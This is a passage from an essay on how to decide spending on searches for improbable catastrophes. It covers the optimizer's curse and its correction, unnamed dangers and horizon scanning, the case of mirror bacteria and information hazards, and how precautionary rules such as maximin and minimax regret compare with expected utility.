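So the result that a thousandfold larger loss needs only a fourfold larger budget depends on knowing how good the search is. Tatsuno and Kisi suggest scattering dummies that give off the same signals as the real object and counting how many the searcher finds. In one of their examples, this cuts the expected search time by about two-thirds for the same chance of finding the object. Dummies could also help measure the hit rate of a search for a threat that has never occurred, provided they resemble the real threat.

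No version of the formula sets a limit if the stakes are unlimited, since the budget then has no ceiling either.

### Why the worst-looking threat is usually overestimated

The budget also depends on the estimate of pL, and an agency that picks the worst of many threats is likely to have overestimated that threat's pL. This can happen even if its estimates are too high as often as they are too low, because a threat is more likely to rank worst when its estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

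If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, found that this overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than they had first reported. It averages 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart and nearly disappears when they are three apart.

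Comparing more threats makes the effect larger. Suppose a ministry assesses 30 threats, each with a true probability of 1 in a million, and its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 100 times too high, so the ministry will believe it has found a threat with a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

The logarithmic budget limits the waste from such an error but does not remove it. If an agency thinks the expected loss is $100 billion when it is $1 billion, it will spend $691 million on the search instead of $230 million. The extra $461 million averts only $99 million of expected loss.

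*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by one of the statisticians who independently analysed the problem in 2007, stresses that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, which may still be the best one available. This is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, because an upward bias at the top of the list doesn't change the order. It can fail when some estimates are much rougher than others, since rough estimates are more likely to be far too high.

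The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this with 30 imaginary charities. The number of lives they save per million dollars averages zero, with a standard deviation of 100. Half are well studied, with estimates that are off by about 50 lives, and half are speculative, with estimates that are off by about 200. The table gives the average results for the best-looking charity in each group.

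| Group | Estimated lives saved | Lives really saved |
|---|---|---|
| Well studied | 194 | 155 |
| Speculative | 388 | 78 |

Someone who relied on the raw estimates would choose a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time and would usually be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to ranking threats by expected deaths. A wide search is especially prone to this error because the least understood threats have the roughest estimates.

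### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent would have expected before making it:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average,

α = 1 / [1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²].

For titotal's well-studied charities, α is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and for the speculative ones it is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. With a prior average of zero, multiplying by α reduces the top estimate from 194 to 155 for the well-studied charities and from 388 to 78 for the speculative ones. The reduced figures match the true averages. In the simulations, the corrected ranking picked a well-studied charity 90 per cent of the time and made the right choice between the two groups 75 per cent of the time.

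Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to giving in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares it to choosing a restaurant, where most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over 5 stars from three. A beer-rating site he cites accounts for this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. By that method, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score about 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews would score 4.70.

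Karnofsky then turns to Pascal's mugging. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that a particular action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is

X / (X² + 1),

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a mugger who exaggerates more is less persuasive.

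Karnofsky also objects to discounting a doubtful estimate by a fixed amount. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* describes someone who claims that a billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk would save 10²⁰ years of healthy life. When a critic rejects the calculation, the advocate asks the critic to grant only a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is right, which still leaves a million healthy years for each dollar. The post raises the concern that the same argument would support many conflicting causes. Under Karnofsky's approach, the critic should discount the claim more heavily the further it goes beyond the evidence.

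However, the correction depends on the prior, which is hard to justify. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting but denied that a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, is right for cases like the mugging. His objection is strong because Karnofsky's curve gives a prior probability of about 3 in 10⁸⁹ to an action whose value is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent is practically certain from the start that nobody can affect very large stakes. A curve that fell more slowly could give larger claims more weight.

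Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread in cost-effectiveness matters. He assumed that an estimate of $100 to save a life described a charity in the top 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one would save a life for about $4,500. If they differed only by a factor of 10, it would save a life for about $260.

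The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) question where the probability distributions for the correction would come from. They instead propose choosing an option that is good enough over the widest range of possible errors. This avoids the need for a prior, but someone still has to decide what is good enough. titotal adds that nobody observes the true values or the errors separately, and that similar estimates often share mistakes. GiveWell does not apply a general correction, though it multiplies the benefit found in research on deworming by 0.13 because so much of the evidence comes from one experiment.

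Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, points out that estimates of tiny probabilities can be too high on average even when they are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, because the upward errors are larger. He concludes that decision-makers should often scale such estimates down, but should scale a surprisingly low estimate up. Because the downward correction is always finite, some offers remain large enough to accept.

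The average can also stay high after a correction. Suppose a ministry believes that a certain kind of threat typically has a probability of 1 in a million, give or take a factor of 10. It estimates the probability of a well-studied threat at 1 in 100,000, with errors of about a factor of 3, and that of a speculative one at 1 in 10,000, with errors of about a factor of 100. After a correction on the logarithmic scale, the middle estimates are about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 400,000, so the well-studied threat looks more likely.

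A utility-maximiser, however, uses the average over all the values the true probability might have. The averages are about 1 in 93,000 for the well-studied threat and 1 in 48,000 for the speculative one, because the speculative threat might be far more likely than the middle estimate. The correction therefore shrinks a tenfold difference to a twofold one without reversing it.

Uncertainty about a speculative threat is a better reason to study it than to buy an expensive remedy. The value of information gives people a reason to check a rough estimate if they allow for its errors. Karnofsky complained that people who take such estimates literally have no reason to pay for sceptical inquiry, but that is true only if they treat the estimates as settled.

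### Dividing money between searching, prevention and resilience

Besides searching for improbable catastrophes, an agency can spend money on preventing known threats or on general resilience, such as food stocks, which would limit the damage from several kinds of disaster. The stopping rule applies to all three uses. The agency should put each dollar where it averts the most expected loss, so that the last dollar spent on each use averts the same amount.

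Suppose one budget funds the search above, with its expected loss of $1 billion, as well as prevention and resilience. Prevention could avert up to $3 billion and resilience up to $2 billion. Both have the same kind of diminishing returns as the search, but s is $1 billion for prevention and $400 million for resilience. The best division depends on the total budget.

| Total budget | Searching | Resilience | Prevention | Loss averted by the last dollar |
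|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $75 million | $25 million | Nothing | $4.70 |
| $500 million | $132 million | $251 million | $117 million | $2.67 |
| $1.97 billion | $230 million | $644 million | $1.1 billion | $1.00 |

These figures are invented, and with different ones prevention could come first. But they show how the best share to spend on a search can fall from most of a small budget to only an eighth of a large one.

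The three uses also affect one another. If food stocks halved the loss from the undiscovered threat, the best search budget would fall by about $69 million. A search may make prevention more valuable by showing where to aim it. For similar reasons, Barrett, who compared asteroid deflection with food stockpiles, recommends assessing all the major risks and remedies together. Resilience also helps when a search has missed the threat.

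### What repeated false alarms cost

The calculations so far assume that people will respond to the next alarm as readily as to the last. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, provides some evidence about whether they do. It compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings had been false. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people, after allowing for other differences. The most likely explanation is that residents had stopped taking shelter.

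The evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people on the Carolina coast who had faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. They found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation order for the first had made people less willing to leave for the second. The results may differ from those for tornadoes because people can follow a hurricane for days and see why it missed them, whereas a tornado warning gives them minutes and often no visible sign of danger. This suggests that an agency can keep some trust by explaining why an alarm was reasonable.

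Lost trust matters more when an agency runs many searches, because a false alarm from one can weaken the response to all of them. Suppose a government pays for 100 searches a year, each costing $230 million and averting $900 million of expected loss, and each false alarm makes it 5 per cent less likely to act on any alarm the following year. One false alarm then costs $4.5 billion in lost protection. For a search with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, this adds an expected cost of $45 million, far less than the search's net benefit of $670 million. If the chance is above about 15 per cent, the expected cost exceeds the net benefit, even if checking each false alarm costs nothing.

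An agency can reduce this problem by publishing probabilities and matching its response to them. Astronomers did this with the asteroid 2024 YR4. They hadn't told anyone to evacuate, so they had no order to retract when the chance of an impact fell to almost zero.

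## Looking for dangers nobody has named

To set a search budget, an agency needs a probability and a possible loss for each threat. It has neither for a threat that none of its staff has thought of. The value of information is a sum over possible states of the world, so it leaves out any threat the agency hasn't listed. Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness. It differs from judging a threat impossible, because the agency has made no judgement about the threat at all.

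Suppose a government in 1930 had listed everything that might end civilisation. The list would probably have included war and disease but not nuclear weapons, since scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Yet H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. A threat can be missing from a list because nobody has the concepts to describe it, or because somebody has mentioned it but nobody has examined it. A search is much more likely to succeed in the second case.

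### A category for everything else

The simplest proposal is to assign a probability to "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. A government in 1930 could have given it 5 per cent without knowing anything about nuclear fission.

The probability of the catch-all hypothesis, "something else is happening", is hard to update. Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and nobody can say how likely a strange laboratory result would be under a hypothesis that doesn't specify what is happening.

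Research into unnamed dangers is also hard to value. Suppose there is a 1 in 30 chance that an unnamed danger will kill 8 billion people this century, and a research programme would either lower or raise that chance by a thousandth of its size. Lowering it would save about 267,000 lives in expectation. Raising it, perhaps by discovering something dangerous, would cause as many expected deaths. An agency that thinks the programme has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm will expect it to save about 53,000 lives on balance. An agency that reverses those odds will expect it to cause about 53,000 deaths. Evidence about known dangers does little to settle which agency is right.

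DiGiovanni argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the possibilities people know about barely constrain how to model the rest, and may be a biased sample. On this view, someone who cares impartially about all consequences often has no grounds for preferring one act to another. In reply, *Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats unawareness as a limit on how much an agent can compute, and argues that once the agent allows for this limit, only ordinary uncertainty remains, which precise probabilities can handle.

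The reply works better for dangers an agency could have identified with more time than for dangers it lacks the concepts to describe. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest for an agent that counts every consequence into the distant future. A ministry concerned with the next few decades has fewer unknown consequences to consider, and it must spend its budget on something even if it suspends judgement.

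### When a new possibility appears

An agent also needs a way to revise its probabilities when someone adds a possibility to the list. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Suppose an agency investigating a mass death of seabirds gives poisoning a probability of 60 per cent, influenza 30 per cent and starvation 10 per cent. A biologist then suggests toxic algae, and the agency gives it 20 per cent. The other three shrink proportionally, to 48, 24 and 8 per cent, so poisoning is still twice as likely as influenza. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

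In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose the agency thought poisoning more likely than influenza because the birds died near a factory. Someone then raises a new possibility, that the factory's warm waste water might attract ducks that carry influenza. This weakens the reason for favouring poisoning, so the ratio of the two probabilities should change.

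An agent cannot choose what she is unaware of, and each new possibility takes her by surprise. Yet people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A ministry could notice, for example, that new technologies have produced more unexpected dangers than old ones, and examine new technologies first.

Statisticians have a method for a simpler version of this problem. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free observations, published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before is roughly

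number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations.

If a ministry has identified the causes of 200 outbreaks, and six of those causes appear only once, the next outbreak has about a 3 per cent chance of having a new cause. This estimate assumes that future outbreaks come from the same mix of causes as past ones, but a new technology can change the mix. The method also needs past events to count, and there are no past human extinctions.

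### Guesses at the unforeseen share

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimate of the risk from unnamed dangers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unforeseen human causes at about 1 in 30, a fifth of the total. He gave engineered pandemics the same 1 in 30 and nuclear war only 1 in 1,000. He warned that each figure could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, so the chance of a catastrophe from unforeseen causes could be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

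In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, while their medians for AI, nuclear war and pathogens add up to about 0.47 per cent. The gap is only a rough guide to the risk from unlisted causes, because medians for separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total. It may be due more to adding medians than to hidden dangers.

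Nearly all the dangers that dominate Ord's list would have been missing from a list made in 1930, which is some evidence that unnamed dangers make up a large share of the total risk. But one comparison across 90 years can't show whether that share is 20 per cent or 50 per cent.

People may also give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how likely each was. When several major causes were removed from the list, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by far less than they should have. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

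### Methods of looking

Horizon scanning is the most direct way to look for unnamed dangers. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues describe it in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* as identifying emerging issues early enough to act on them. Their panel of conservation specialists has repeated the exercise every year. Members collect suggestions from colleagues, score them privately, discuss the leading ones and score them again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s to keep the most senior person from deciding the result.

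The panel looks for issues that are new but have a realistic chance of becoming important. According to The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), specific issues, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, have been more successful than vague ones. Favoring specific issues may exclude some of the worst dangers, which are hard to describe precisely at first. Other scans are broader, such as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), which draws on 192 scientists and technologists from many disciplines.

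Structured expert elicitation is more useful once someone has named a danger. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know, and the organisers then give more weight to those who did well. This improves estimates of a quantity everyone can describe, but it can't produce a possibility that none of the experts has considered.

In a scenario exercise, officials act out their response to an imagined disaster. In 2016, the British government's Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and revealed that the country was not ready for a severe one. Some of the weaknesses it exposed, such as the lack of capacity in social care, also mattered when a coronavirus pandemic came instead. But the public inquiry into that pandemic concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong disease. An exercise can help with a danger that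 nobody named, provided officials fix the weaknesses it reveals and don't plan only for the disaster they rehearsed.

Scientists can also examine a new technology before it spreads. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one organism to another. They agreed to restrict their own experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules the following year.

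### How well past scans did

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, checked what had become of the 15 issues in the first conservation scan.

| Outcome after ten years | Issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects, a good result given that the panel chose them partly because few people knew about them. But some of the reviewers had also taken part in the original scan, and the review covered only the issues the panel chose. People searching for catastrophes also need to know how many important issues the panel missed. Reviewers could estimate this by listing the decade's surprises and checking how many the panel had considered.

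Naming an issue also doesn't guarantee that anyone will study it. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* identifies questions from another expert list that had relatively few published reviews after a decade, even though people still considered them highly relevant.

Even so, a scan this cheap can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. The Applied Ecologist gives the conservation scan's annual budget as £9,000. If a successful scan would avert a loss of £1 billion, the scans break even when about 1 in 110,000 succeeds. If the participants' time makes the true cost ten times higher, about 1 in 11,000 must succeed. An agency can estimate the success rate from past scans, without assigning a probability to any unnamed threat. For global catastrophes, that record is very short, and mirror bacteria are one of the few cases in it.

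### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely of the opposite forms. They do not exist, and evolution could not produce them from existing life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

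*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) traces the first warning about mirror life to 1992, when chemists at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few biologists took the warning seriously because the technology seemed remote. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. They recommended work towards mirror bacteria, which they hoped would help them make new drugs and understand the origin of life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease.

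The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks in about 2016. Someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking at mirror life, and in 2019 the funder began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study this and other dangers. The more Esvelt read about immunology and ecology, the more worried he became. In February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him.

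By late 2023 the group had turned this into a formal test, asking experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier stages of an immune response, in which cells detect invaders using molecules that depend on handedness. Glass also became convinced, as did Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant to work on mirror life.

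In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in the journal *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. Although most of them had been sceptical at the start, they concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that medicines and other countermeasures could protect against only a fraction of the harm, and that laboratory safeguards could fail.

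They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms or fund attempts to create them unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They proposed no new restrictions on most research with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

The paper gives no probability of catastrophe, but we don't need a precise one to decide against creating the bacteria. Suppose giving them up would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1.6 million, the world average that NASA's asteroid team used in 2003, the loss from extinction would be about $12,800 trillion. Avoiding the bacteria is then worthwhile if creating them has more than a 1 in 13 million chance of killing everyone. Adamala and colleagues argue that the benefits are limited because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

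### What scientists dispute

Few scientists argue for creating mirror bacteria, but scientists disagree about how serious the danger is and which related research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and thinks calls for a broad moratorium on early research are premature. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that this danger was about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted research on it to continue.

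Some critics note that certain sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in dangerous microbes, and that the immune system recognises both. This shows that handedness alone doesn't prevent the immune system from detecting a molecule, but an organism with every molecule reversed might still be much harder to detect. Experiments with individual mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty without anyone building a mirror organism.

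The search may also have been biased. Esvelt and Relman began by looking for someone to prove them wrong, which is good practice, but the people who joined the group and wrote the report were mostly those who had become convinced. Esvelt says nobody has since made a serious case against the hypothesis. That is some evidence for it, though scientists who think a danger is remote have little reason to spend months refuting it.

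The hardest practical question is what a ban should cover. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would prohibit mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins the way ordinary ribosomes make ordinary proteins. Zhu thinks they could make medicines more efficiently. A ban this wide might cost far more than the $1 billion in the calculation above, and it would prevent a catastrophe only if someone would otherwise have gone on to create a mirror organism.

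In a workshop poll described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 31 per cent of participants opposed prohibition and 27 per cent supported it, but 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

### What funders and international bodies did

In response to the warning, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities quickly announced that they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be trying to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded projects in the past.

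Official bodies have mostly issued advice. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, and that a 2025 conference issued a statement saying nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026 the World Health Organization warned of plausible catastrophic harm, and the next month the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* recommended international guardrails well before the technology becomes possible.

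None of these measures is legally binding. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges the United States to commit not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so. The paper also recommends starting work now on laws and treaties, which take a long time to agree.

### When naming a danger can help cause it

Publishing a warning about a technology might give someone the idea of misusing it, whereas a warning about an asteroid doesn't make an impact more likely. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Both detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a general idea without details can be hazardous. Drawing attention to something already known can also increase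 the risk. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it is drawn. It has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck more than care. As an example, he considers what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

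The record of past inventions is little comfort. If people have made 10,000 important inventions without drawing a black ball, the chance per invention could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, the next 10,000 inventions would have a 95 per cent chance of including a black ball. The record is also weak evidence for the same reason that humanity's long survival is, because nobody would be left to observe a worse one.

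Searchers try to identify a catastrophic discovery before anyone makes it, but describing it in enough detail could amount to making it. Whether publishing a warning reduces the risk depends partly on who might cause the disaster. Suppose well-meaning scientists have a 1 in 100 chance of causing it by accident, and malicious people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it on purpose. If a warning cuts the risk of an accident to 1 in 1,000 but raises the risk of a deliberate disaster to 1 in 2,000, the total risk falls from about 1 per cent to 0.15 per cent. If only malicious people could cause the disaster, the same warning would make it five times as likely.

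The *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* makes this kind of argument for publishing. It predicts that, without a warning, well-intentioned research would eventually lead to mirror bacteria. It argues that a warning would give malicious people little practical help, because creating the bacteria would take many skilled scientists and a large budget. James Smith, who leads a charity set up to address the danger, told 80,000 Hours that estimates of the cost run from $500 million to $1 billion. Publishing early also gave governments time to set limits while the technical barriers were still high.

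More generally, openness lets outsiders find mistakes in an argument and lets people learn of dangers they could then avoid. Secrecy may also fail, since others can make the same discovery. CADE's *Scientific Advisory Board calls for global commitment to open science* reports that the UN's scientific advisers, who want guardrails on mirror life, have also urged governments to share research openly. These positions are compatible if scientists share most research and withhold only details that would help someone cause a catastrophe.

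Leaving the decision to individual researchers creates a further problem, which Bostrom and two colleagues called the "unilateralist's curse". If ten groups independently discover something that nobody should publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish. Consulting others first reduces this risk. Before publishing, the mirror-life group spent nearly three years discussing its concerns with a widening circle of experts, and its members briefed several governments. But private consultation limits criticism to people the group chooses to approach, and Zhu and other sceptics could challenge the full argument only once it was public.

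## How precautionary policy decides the same cases

UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium on mirror life without first estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Many governments treat unproven dangers the same way, following some version of the precautionary principle. Others compare costs and benefits in money. Either method can lead to a different answer from expected utility, including on whether to search for improbable catastrophes.

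### The principle in public documents

Precautionary policy aims to guard against possible serious harms without waiting for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what supporters of precaution want to avoid. Regulators did little about asbestos while scientists lacked proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

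Countries around the North Sea adopted an early version of the precautionary principle in 1987 to control pollution. The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed to at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or permanent harm may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

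This requirement is weak because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any action. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as the reason. The health ministry could therefore open its clinics under the Rio wording if it justified the choice by the 500 lives saved and not by the lack of proof that the pathogen exists.

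About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted people to take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public", to bear the burden of proof.

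Defenders usually take this to mean that a company must meet some agreed standard, though critics sometimes take it to mean that the company must prove with certainty that its product is safe. Toxicologists often set such a standard by taking a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments and dividing it by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people.

The burden of proof affects who searches for dangers. If a company can sell a product until someone shows that it is harmful, the company has a reason not to investigate. If it must first show that the product is safe, it has to look for dangers itself. A government can therefore get a search done without paying for it, although the company doing the search will hope to find nothing.

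This works only for dangers that come from an activity somebody proposes. Asteroids and viruses that evolve in wild animals have no proponent. The Wingspread wording applies to activities, so it makes nobody responsible for looking for natural threats.

### Choosing the best worst case

Several philosophers have tried to turn the precautionary principle into a precise decision rule. The most common proposal is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how probable the outcomes are.

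*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea how likely each outcome is would be wise to follow maximin and choose B. If the chance of the bullet were only one in 10 million, A might be the better choice.

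Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a second option is worth 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
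- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all four conditions. Nobody has a reliable probability of disaster, and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. The feared outcome is mass death, and immunologists have described how it could happen. If everyone refrains from making the bacteria, this disaster cannot occur.

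Maximin implies, strangely, that the ministry should open the clinics rather than search for the pathogen, however likely the search is to save humanity. Everyone could die under either option, because a search might miss the pathogen or find it when no remedy exists. The two worst cases differ only in that 500 patients would die sooner if the ministry searched. The rule suits decisions to give up a dangerous project, because giving one up can remove the worst case entirely, whereas a search hardly ever can.

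A related rule, minimax regret, gives the opposite answer. An option's regret in a given scenario is the gap between what it achieves and what the best option would have achieved, and the agent picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the pathogen exists and a search would have led to a remedy, the regret from choosing the clinics is nearly 8 billion lives. In every other scenario, the regret from choosing the search is only 500 lives. Minimax regret therefore favours the search, however small the chance that it succeeds.

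The two rules can conflict in ordinary policy too. In an example from Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding an iron compound to a dying lake may save it but will harm animals that drink from it. Hansson scores the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
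| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. But minimax regret favours adding iron, which has a maximum regret of 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, and defenders of minimax regret disagree.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against the worst case whenever an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And some dangers have no known probability. The first two reasons concern human mistakes, so an agent that calculated expected utility correctly would have a reason to use a different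 rule only when probabilities are unknown.

Sunstein is much more critical of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he thinks it attractive under certain conditions. One condition is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same action. His 2024 article adds that eliminating a technology's worst case can also eliminate its possible "miracles", and that the precautions may create dangers of their own.

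Other critics doubt that maximin captures what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) cites the varied safety practices in navigation against Gardiner's claim to have found a common core. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) proposes basing the principle on risk-avoidance, which means giving more attention to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. A government could then take special care over asteroids, which Gardiner's first condition would exclude because astronomers can estimate their frequency.

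### When the precaution may be catastrophic too

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticised a version of the precautionary principle that he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires precautions against any activity that could cause a catastrophe. He compared it to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that the possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. The usual objection to Pascal, as Turner and Hartzell explain, is that God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe out of caution.

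Manson objects that a precaution might also lead to a catastrophe. A search for unknown pathogens could release one from a laboratory. A ban on mirror biology could prevent the discovery of a drug that would have stopped a plague. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an action, the catastrophe principle forbids both searching, because a pathogen might leak from the laboratory, and not searching, because a dangerous pathogen might go undiscovered. A utility-maximiser can consider which catastrophe is more likely, as it does with the opposite threats in Pascal's mugging, but the catastrophe principle doesn't allow that comparison.

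Nearly all defenders of the precautionary principle therefore require a threat to be plausible. The philosopher David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. In his view, scientific arguments can make a threat plausible, for example by showing that it has a precedent or fits established theory. A plausible threat may still be extremely unlikely, so his test differs from a probability threshold, and splitting a risk into small slices doesn't make it less plausible.

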